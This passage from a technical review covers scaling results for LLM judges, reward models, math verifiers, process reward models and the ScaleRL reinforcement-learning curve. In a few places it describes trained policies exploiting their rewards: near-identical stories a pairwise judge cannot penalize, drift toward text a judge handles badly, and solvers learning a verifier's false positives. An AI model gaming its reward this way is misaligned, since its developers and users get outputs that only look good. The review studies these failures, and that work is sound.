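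where P is the policy's size and R the judge's, with separate constants for answer-only and reasoning judges. Elo here is the average of a run's five best snapshots. With answer-only judges, each doubling of the policy added 176 points and each doubling of the judge added 136, which correspond to winning 73 and 69 percent of comparisons against the smaller version. With reasoning judges the figures were 119 and 116. The fit had an R² of 95.2 percent over 16 configurations.

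The paper uses the term "scaling laws" in its title but presents its fits as descriptive, not predictive. The R² only measures how well the formula matches the runs used to fit it. The grid is sparse, with 16 data points for six constants, and no configuration has repeated runs. The gold judge also selected the five best snapshots and then rated them, which favours runs that fluctuate.

Every run in the grid also kept either the policy or the judge at 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear from the data whether the gains from enlarging each model add up when both are enlarged. For example, there are two ways to forecast the result for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Adding the fitted gain from the larger judge to the 1,645 observed for the 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge gives about 1,890. Adding the gain from the larger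 policy to the 1,630 for the 4-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge gives about 1,806. If the gains overlap, either forecast could be wrong by more than the difference between them.

Even within the grid, some results depart from the slopes. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,488 against 1,437). When 12 billion parameters were split between an 8- and a 4-billion-parameter model, giving the policy the larger share worked better with answer-only judges (1,645 against 1,513), but giving the judge the larger share worked better with reasoning judges (1,488 against 1,402). A rule for splitting a parameter budget would therefore depend on the kind of judge. Parameter count also doesn't measure compute, since a reasoning judge writes far more text per verdict.

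The results support the claim that making the judge larger than the policy can help. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge was the largest answer-only judge, at 14 billion parameters.

In a separate set of runs, the team lowered β in the DPO loss from 0.1 to 0.002, and the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The earlier DPO studies found that very wide KL budgets lowered quality, but these runs showed no such decline across this range of β. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did not use these data to test Gao and colleagues' law, because earlier processing had smoothed the KL values and made some negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

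### What the gold judge rewards

All of these ratings reflect one model's learned preferences in stories. To check them, Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best snapshots of policies trained with answer-only and reasoning judges. Stories from the answer-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent for the win rate, so the audit is inconclusive about which kind of judge trains better policies. They won 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

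The gold ratings in the table imply that answer-only should have won about 27 of the 40 comparisons in one set and 33 of the 40 in the other. That is 75 percent overall, well above the audit's interval. The second judge evidently didn't share the gold judge's strong preference. It is also a Qwen3 model, so a human panel could disagree even more.

The stories themselves also give reason for doubt. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94 percent of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A reader of many stories would notice this repetition at once, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt has no access to the others and so no basis for penalizing it.

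The gold judge and the answer-only proxies are also all fine-tuned Qwen3 models that answer without reasoning. On text unlike their training data, they might all revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, and the answer-only judges would then look better partly because they resemble the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on the same story pairs from early and late in training, but they have not done so. Gao and colleagues' gold model had the same weakness.

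### RM-R1's line through three sizes

Other studies of judge size measure only accuracy, and some draw stronger conclusions from it. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning judges from Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first trained the judges to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and corrected by OpenAI's o3, then trained them further with GRPO. For chat questions, a judge writes its own criteria before it compares two responses, and for mathematics and code it solves the problem first.

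The team averaged each model's accuracy over three benchmarks of response pairs and calculated its improvement from training relative to its original score. The improvement grew with model size, and the three points lay roughly on a line. The team extended that line down to 3 billion parameters and up to 72 billion, without training a model at either size, and wrote that the results "strongly support a scaling law for reasoning reward models".

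Three points are weak support for that. A line has two constants, so only one piece of information remains to check whether the trend is a line at all. The trained models' average scores, 73.9, 77.8 and 81.2, show how much the choice of axis matters. A least-squares line against the number of parameters puts a 72-billion-parameter judge at about 92, while a line against the logarithm of that number puts it at about 85. (These forecasts use final scores, whereas Chen and colleagues plotted the relative improvement.)

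They also trained a second set of judges, at the same three sizes, from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The scores of these judges don't follow a line: they were 69.2 at 7 billion parameters, 79.6 at 14 billion and 81.5 at 32 billion. Extrapolating from the first two sizes would have greatly overestimated the third score.

Chen and colleagues show that training a judge to reason raises its accuracy. At 32 billion parameters, their judge averaged 81.2, against 77.4 for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly. The advantage was 0.5 points on the widely used RewardBench benchmark and 7.1 on RMB, another benchmark. They contrast their judges with scalar reward models, which often did not improve with size. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 73.9 and its 20-billion-parameter one 73.6.

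Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in a popular training set, Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. In about 30 percent of the pairs, the rejected response contained a formatting marker that the preferred response lacked. A judge could learn to spot the marker and look accurate on similar data without assessing the responses. They removed those pairs.

### Voting

A scalar reward model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge writes a different judgment each time, so developers can combine several verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM-27B for this purpose in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model writes its own principles for judging a question, critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. The team adds up each response's scores from several samples, which also breaks ties. For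 example, two responses that both get an 8 in one sample might total 61 and 64 over eight samples.

They also trained a second, scalar model to predict which samples had reached a correct verdict, and counted only the half it rated highest. The table shows results for their judge, averaged over four benchmark scores, and for two judges from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which write a long chain of reasoning before choosing between two responses.

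| Judge | Test | One verdict | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | average of four scores | 67.9 | 70.6 (8 votes), 71.0 (32 votes) |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, filtered votes | average of four scores | 67.9 | 72.0 (8 votes), 72.8 (32 votes) |
| RRM-7B | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 (16 votes) |
| RRM-32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 (16 votes) |
| RRM-7B | picking the best of 32 answers | 66.8 | 68.2 (5 votes) |
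| RRM-32B | picking the best of 32 answers | 77.4 | 79.7 (5 votes) |

The gains from voting shrink quickly. Going from 8 to 32 votes quadruples the compute but adds only 0.4 points without the filter and 0.8 with it. DeepSeek-GRM's starting score of 67.9 also makes voting look better than it is, because it comes from a single random sample. The same judge scored 69.9 when it always chose the most likely next token. Against that baseline, 8 votes add 0.7 points and 32 votes add 1.1. Adding the filter raises the 32-vote gain to 2.9 points, so most of the improvement comes from the filter.

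Voting would help much more if a judge's errors were independent. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time would reach about 84 percent with a majority of five independent verdicts. In another test of *Reward Reasoning Model*, on pairs of answers, five votes raised RRM-7B's accuracy only from 70.3 to 72.4 percent. The judge mostly makes the same mistake on the same pair each time, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared the biases of their training data.

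Liu and colleagues claim that repeated votes from a small judge can do better than a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from their 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter one, and with filtering, 8 votes gave the best result. But generating one token in each of 32 votes uses 864 billion parameters in total, more than the larger judge has. The larger judge is also a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the verdicts are about equally long, voting saves memory but not compute.

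At smaller sizes, using a larger judge was clearly more efficient than voting with a smaller one. Sixteen votes from RRM-7B used 3.5 times as many parameters per token as one verdict from RRM-32B, but scored 84.8 on RewardBench, compared with 91.2 for the larger model. Voting makes more sense when a developer already has the largest judge that fits on the hardware, or when larger judges no longer perform better.

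Voting also adds a lot of computation inside a training loop. Raychev and colleagues needed 384 verdicts at every step, or about 177,000 over a run. Sixteen votes for each verdict would have raised the total to nearly 3 million. They found only modest gains in accuracy from 5 or 16 votes and used one. Liu and colleagues say that inefficiency hinders the large-scale use of generative judges in online reinforcement learning, although running eight samples in parallel adds little delay.

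### Longer reasoning

A judge can also use more compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and its average accuracy improved clearly as the limit rose. They trained a separate judge for each limit, so the gain reflects longer training samples as well as longer verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* instead cut off the reasoning of trained judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters at different lengths. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at every size. Cutting off a judge that has learned to reason at length probably lowers its accuracy more than training it to be brief, which would exaggerate the value of long reasoning.

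Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long chains of reasoning, on 300 RewardBench examples, and it did worse than their own 236-billion-parameter judge. But DeepSeek-R1 had no special training as a judge, so their test provides little evidence about reasoning in models trained for the task.

Whether reasoning helps a judge also depends on the type of question. *Reward Reasoning Model* compared its judges with answer-only versions trained on the same data. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 98.3 with reasoning and 90.9 without. On difficult chat questions, it scored 81.1 with reasoning and 85.1 without. A chain of reasoning lets a judge check a calculation, which is also why developers of mathematics verifiers use it, but it seems to help less on questions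 of taste.

The paper's test of usefulness is less conclusive. It used GPT-4o, RRM-7B and RRM-32B to label 80,000 pairs of responses, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policy scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard before training, and 51.9, 53.8 and 55.4 after training on the labels from GPT-4o, RRM-7B and RRM-32B respectively, with margins of error of about 2 to 3 points. RRM-32B's 9-point lead over RRM-7B on RewardBench shrank to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error. The labels were also fixed before training, so the policies could not drift towards text that the judge handled badly, which is how the creative-writing policies and RRM-32B's policy in *R-Align* went wrong.

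## Verifiers and process reward models in mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a program can often compare a solution's final answer with the known one, so developers can train a verifier, a model that judges solutions, without preference data. An outcome verifier estimates whether a whole solution is correct, and a process reward model scores each step. Both are most useful on problems whose answers are unknown, where a model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. Developers can also use a verifier's score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

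### Verification against a larger model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. At test time, the fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

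The solver trained for only two epochs. With more training, its solutions became too alike, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell, even though its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But if compute per token is proportional to parameters, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller models takes about seven times as much compute as writing one answer with the larger model.

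Verification did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the verifier memorizes the right answers before it learns what correct reasoning looks like. The 175-billion-parameter verifier began to help with fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter one. With the same training set, a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so the small verifier may have relied on coarse cues.

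"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" extrapolates only the results of fine-tuning without a verifier. If accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model tested has. The paper calls this estimate naive. It fits no curve to the verifier's results.

### Labels for each step

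A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains an error but not where the error is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the individual steps of a GPT-4 model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and for each wrong solution the labels stop at the first error.

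Their process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of those steps gets 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.25. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, so the product also favours shorter solutions.

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and compared three ways of choosing among them. An outcome verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The process reward model did better than both however many solutions were sampled, and its lead grew with the number of samples. At best it solved 78.2 percent of the problems.

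This comparison varies both the kind of label and the choice of data. The outcome verifier was trained on more than ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the annotators mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model rated highly. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues replaced the annotators with their large process reward model, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold model, and trained smaller verifiers on its labels. Both kinds of verifier were trained on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. Step labels gave better best-of-500 results at every dataset size. However, because the labels came from a process reward model, the test can't measure the effect of that model's mistakes.

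In the small-scale runs, selecting convincing wrong solutions for labelling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting solutions at random. This estimate comes from the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, already fell slightly below its line.

Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that step labels and final-answer labels led to similar accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale. In their own curves, a small amount of step labelling matches a large amount of outcome labelling, and step labelling does better when both grow.

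On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome verifier and 61.3 percent for majority voting. These exams differ only modestly from the training problems, and *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail to generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH.

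### Verifiers that write out their checks

The verifiers above output only a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained Gemma models to write a step-by-step check of a solution and then answer Yes or No. The score is the probability of Yes, averaged over up to 32 separately written checks. In one example, a solution to a word problem overlooks the word "each" in the price of two streaming services. A verifier that outputs only a number gave the solution 0.999, while the generative verifier found the error and gave it 0.0015.

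On GSM8K, using a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised accuracy from 73 to 93.4 percent. Verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also helped on harder ones. The generative verifier outperformed a verifier that outputs only a number by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics and 3.5 points on abstract algebra.

Accuracy rose as verifiers grew from 2 to 7 to 9 billion parameters and as they made more checks per solution. Two checks beat a single check in which the verifier always chose the most likely next token. The paper does not fit a formula to these trends. The largest verifier also belongs to a newer generation, Gemma 2, so size alone may not explain its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues also did not count the computation used for the checks when they compared verifiers at the same number of solutions.

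### Splitting compute between solving and verifying

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, added that cost. If a system writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the compute in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV)

For their fine-tuned verifiers λ is 2, so 16 solutions with eight checks each cost 272 units. The same compute would pay for a majority vote over 272 solutions. They compared the two approaches at equal compute:

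| Solver | Test | Compute the verifier needed to match voting | Best gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 3.8 percent, at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 5.4 percent, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7 percent, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5 percent, at 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double, at 256 times |

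AIME is a difficult high-school contest. Voting beat the verifier at small budgets in every case. On MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, since more votes only confirm the most common answer. The verifier can pick out a rare correct solution, which helps most on hard problems.

Singhi and colleagues then fitted a law for the best split. They measured accuracy on 128 MATH problems with up to 128 solutions and 128 checks of each, found the best S and V for every budget, and obtained

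S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution. Once each solution gets several checks, total compute is close to λSV, so the two exponents must add up to roughly one whatever the data look like. The fit is informative mainly about how to divide any growth, and it gives solutions the larger share. Other models showed the same tendency, but Singhi and colleagues did not use the law to forecast the best split at a budget beyond their data.

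### A worked example

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula that explains why more solutions eventually stop helping. Let p be the probability that the solver gets a problem right, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A given solution is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted solution, and fails when there is none, its accuracy after n solutions is

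(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution. It approaches 1 as n grows, so accuracy approaches a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

Suppose a solver is right 30 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. The probability that a solution is both correct and accepted is a = 0.24, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.31, so the ceiling is a/s = 77.4 percent.

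| Solutions | At least one is correct | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 77.2% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 77.4% |

With one sampled solution, the verifier only lowers accuracy, because it rejects some correct answers. Sixteen solutions almost always include a correct one, but the system still submits a wrong one more than a fifth of the time, and further sampling does not change that.

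Now let the system check every solution twice and accept it only if both checks agree. If the errors are independent, the verifier accepts 64 percent of correct solutions and 1 percent of wrong ones, which lifts the ceiling to 96.5 percent. Suppose a check costs as much as a solution. Each budget then buys fewer solutions when the system checks them twice:

| Budget | One check per solution | Two checks per solution |
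|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.1% (6 solutions) | 56.8% (4 solutions) |
| 24 | 76.5% (12 solutions) | 80.1% (8 solutions) |
| 48 | 77.4% (24 solutions) | 93.7% (16 solutions) |

At a budget of 12, the extra solutions help more than the extra checks, but at 24 the checks help more. Singhi and colleagues measured the same kind of crossover, in which heavy verification helps only once there are enough solutions to choose from.

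If the second check always repeats the first verdict, the ceiling stays at 77.4 percent and the budget of 12 yields 59.9 percent instead of 69.1. Real verifiers share some of their errors, as a judge's repeated votes do. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting among judges lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of correct ones, as it did on MATH-500.

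### Hard problems and strict verifiers

The example also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in Iyengar's MATH sample 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

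The same verifier is far less useful on such problems. If the solver is right 3 percent of the time and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the ceiling falls from 77.4 to 20 percent, because the verifier accepts more wrong solutions than correct ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect when human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed before the verifier accepted one, the more often the accepted solution was wrong.

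A verifier that rejects many correct solutions can therefore be the better choice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones on MATH-500. The 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AceMath* was stricter, accepting only 2.0 percent of wrong solutions but rejecting 39.2 percent of correct ones. For a solver that is right 30 percent of the time, Iyengar's formula gives a ceiling of about 52 percent with the lenient verifier and about 93 percent with the strict one. The lenient verifier is better with one or two solutions, the two are level at three, and the strict one is better from four onwards. The comparison is rough, because *AceMath*'s figures come from artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to catch than a solver's own mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification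 Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also finds, in theory and practice, that precision matters more than recall once there are many candidates.

The best split thus depends on the solver, the verifier and the problem, which argues against a universal exponent. Iyengar estimated the quantities in the formula from a small set of labelled solutions, typically 8 to 64 per problem, and used the formula to choose the allocation. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) finds that the best split differs even from one problem to the next, so any fixed policy uses too much compute on easy problems or searches too little on hard ones.

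Iyengar's formula is also the only one here tested as a forecast well beyond the data used to fit it. When false positives capped accuracy, it predicted accuracy at larger numbers of samples better than a fitted power law did. It was no better than the power law at predicting how often at least one solution is correct, which often follows a power law, or for systems that submit the highest-scoring solution, as most systems in this section do.

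### When more search lowers accuracy

Accuracy in the worked example never falls as more solutions are sampled, because the system picks at random among the accepted ones. Cobbe and colleagues instead picked the highest-scoring solution. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They suggest that a longer search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

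In Iyengar's analysis, accuracy under highest-score selection approaches the share of correct solutions at the very top of the score range as the number of sampled solutions grows, and that share can be lower than the share a little further down. Suppose 80 percent of solutions that score in the top 2 percent are correct, but only half of those in the top 0.1 percent are, because a few kinds of wrong solution get extreme scores. Searching through thousands of solutions then gives lower accuracy than searching through 50. This resembles the extremal Goodhart effect that Gao and colleagues blamed for overoptimization.

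One remedy is to let several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied verifiers that guide the search itself by deciding which partial solutions to continue. Their early advantage over plain repeated sampling was gone by 16 samples, for both outcome verifiers and process reward models. The losses were worse on MATH than on GSM8K, and worse still on problems unlike the verifier's training data. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model kept its lead when choosing among more than a thousand solutions, but it was a GPT-4 model trained on 800,000 human labels, and it ranked finished solutions from the same solver that had written its training data.

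Even when accuracy rises with more samples, the result can be misleading if a program grades only the final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks of the reasoning. Some solutions reached the right answer through incorrect steps, and the gap between automatic and manual scores persisted at every number of samples tested.

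### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, so grading it depends on the verifier. Researchers have scaled up checking much further for proofs than for word problems. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) scaled two methods to millions of tokens. In one, a model grades each proof, and in the other, it chooses among several. Combining them worked best. Reinforcement learning improved the verifiers' scores on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer, which Mahdavi and colleagues take as a sign that the models often reward style or procedure over validity.

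Repeating the same check on a proof soon stops helping. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gave each proof between 1 and 64 judgments and measured how many wrong proofs a verifier could catch while rejecting at most 5 percent of correct ones. On a set of Putnam competition problems, one model caught 41.4 percent of wrong proofs with 16 judgments and 39.7 percent with 64. On a second set of proofs, it caught 35.6 percent with either number. Most curves of the share caught against the number of judgments flattened within the first few dozen judgments.

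Another option is to accept a proof only if all k runs of the verifier accept it, as in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). More runs catch more errors but also reject more sound proofs, as in the two-check example.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the choice of verifiers strongly affected how many wrong proofs were accepted. The search used two versions of a Nemotron model, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, with eight judgments from each. In an audit of 300 proofs, the imitation-trained version alone accepted eight wrong ones. Adding the other version's judgments removed six of these and cut the false-accept rate from 4.5 to 1.1 percent, an improvement that extra judgments from a single model had not produced in the Putnam test. Adding a third, more lenient version instead would have removed only two. Accepting proofs with 14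 of the 16 votes instead of all 16 raised the false-accept rate to 17 percent and let in one incorrect proof for every correct one it recovered.

These results are measured curves and operating points, with no fitted scaling law. The datasets are small because experts have to grade proofs by hand. *ProofVerifier* (2026), for example, tests selection on 18 problems with 48 graded proofs each, so its curves can't extend past 48 candidates.

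### Verifiers as rewards

When developers use a verifier as a training reward, the solver learns to produce the same false positives. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process reward models can exploit quirks in the step scores without reasoning better. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this by improving the verifier along with the solver. It trains a proof verifier and uses it to train the proof generator. It then uses more verification compute to label proofs that are harder to check, and these become training data for the next verifier. A second layer of checking tests whether the errors the verifier reports are real.

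Cobbe, Lightman, Singhi and their colleagues kept the solvers fixed while the verifier chose among their solutions, so their scaling curves may not carry over to training the solver, as Hou and colleagues' best-of-n gains did not fully do.

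## ScaleRL: predicting a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half

When a program can check the answers, a developer can also use compute to train the solver. But a long reinforcement learning run is expensive, and it may stop improving or collapse partway through. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to forecast how such a run would end from its early part. They fitted a curve to many runs on mathematics problems and used it to choose a training recipe called ScaleRL. They then tested the curve and the recipe in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

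### The curve

The formula relates the pass rate R to the compute C, in GPU-hours:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the asymptote. When C equals C_mid, the denominator is 2, so C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. On a logarithmic compute axis the curve is S-shaped, and the exponent B sets how steeply it rises around C_mid.

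Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.20, its asymptote is 0.60 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rates for two values of B are:

| GPU-hours | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.576 |
| 16,000 | 0.556 | 0.594 |
| 100,000 | 0.592 | 0.600 |

With B = 1, doubling the compute from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours adds less than four points, and going on to 100,000 adds less than four more. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute roughly halves the remaining distance to the asymptote if B is 1, and cuts it to about a quarter if B is 2. With a higher B, the run progresses more slowly before the midpoint and faster after it.

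Khatri and colleagues treat B and C_mid as measures of compute efficiency, and they rank recipes by A first. A developer can make up for an inefficient recipe by training longer, but extra training cannot raise performance above A. The efficiency constants are also hard to transfer between laboratories. Wolfe points out that run time varies a great deal with the training software, so GPU-hours have no fixed relation to the amount of computation. If new software doubled training speed on the same GPUs, C_mid would halve while A and B stayed the same.

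The obvious alternative to the S-curve was the power law used in pretraining, which for a pass rate takes the form A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute. At low compute the power law falls towards minus infinity, while a real pass rate starts at R₀, so early measurements distort the fit. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to their longest run. With data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. With data from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards, it gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right asymptote only when fitted to the later part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, so it could not predict the asymptote from early data.

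### Fitting the early part and running on

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team first fine-tuned on reasoning traces. For reinforcement learning they used Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 updates, the model answered each of these 16 times, and its average pass rate over the 16,000 answers became one point on the curve. The standard error from sampling these answers is at most about 0.4 percentage points.

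The ScaleRL fit excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems for most runs, because the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line during that phase and less stable recipes sometimes stall early. To fit the rest, the researchers tried every asymptote from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 with 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They then continued the run and compared the new points with the extended curve.

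For ScaleRL and its variants, the researchers fitted the curve up to 8,000 GPU-hours and trained to 16,000. In the largest test, they fitted it up to 50,000 and trained to 100,000. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and extended a fit made at 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. They report that the later points lay close to the forecast in each case. Refitting the 8-billion-parameter model's curve to its whole run changed the asymptote only from 0.645 to 0.655, and B from 1.70 to 1.56.

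The test was less demanding than it sounds, because the run had nearly flattened out by its halfway point. On the curve fitted to the first half (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93 percent of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent at 100,000. Whatever the starting pass rate, the forecast was therefore at most about three percentage points above a guess that the pass rate would stay where it was.

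The Scout forecast covers the stretch from 90 to 98 percent of the gain, or at most six points. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that these runs stay stable and that the plateau is real. They provide little evidence about whether a fit made earlier, while the pass rate is still climbing steeply, would predict the right ceiling. Such a fit would save a developer far more than half the compute.

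To measure how much the fitted constants vary by chance, Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times. The asymptote, A, varied by at most ±0.015, so they set its margin of error at 0.02 and treated smaller differences between recipes as ties. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. Khatri and colleagues found it harder to set a margin for B, because that margin can depend on A. When two recipes tied on A, they refitted both curves with A fixed at the average of the two asymptotes and preferred the recipe with the higher B.

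### What raised the ceiling

To find a recipe, Khatri and colleagues started from a baseline resembling GRPO and changed one component at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They extended the runs that stayed stable. Two components that deal with the same problem had the largest effects.

Each run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model. The GPUs that generate answers use a slightly older copy of the model, so the training algorithm weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. GRPO clips this ratio to limit how much one update can change the model. If the ratio for a token in a good answer rises above, for example, 1.2, that token stops contributing to the update.

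Wolfe explains that clipping can hurt because rare words such as "wait", which mark points where a model reconsiders its reasoning, start with low probabilities that jump after the first update. Clipping then drops these words from the update just as they become useful. The CISPO loss function caps the weight of such a token but keeps the token in the update. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, only raises the upper clipping limit.

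Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO raised the fitted asymptote by a large margin. GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, did almost as well. DAPO's asymptote also rose and then fell as the clipping limit increased, while CISPO gave about the same result with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Several GSPO runs diverged midway, and on Scout even restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help, so the team chose CISPO.

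The second component was numerical precision. The GPUs that generate answers and those that update the model run different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the ratio differs from 1 even if the model hasn't changed. Computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers on both sides reduced the mismatch, and the fitted asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

Two changes to the data also raised the asymptote in these first experiments. One dropped problems on which all 16 answers received the same reward, since these problems provide no training signal. The other permanently removed any problem that the policy solved at least 90 percent of the time. Three ways of normalizing the rewards performed about equally well.

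PipelineRL immediately sends each updated model to the GPUs generating answers, even if they are halfway through one. It left fewer GPUs idle and mostly improved efficiency. Khatri and colleagues describe the asymptotes with and without it as similar in their main text, but in an appendix they list it among the few choices that shift the asymptote.

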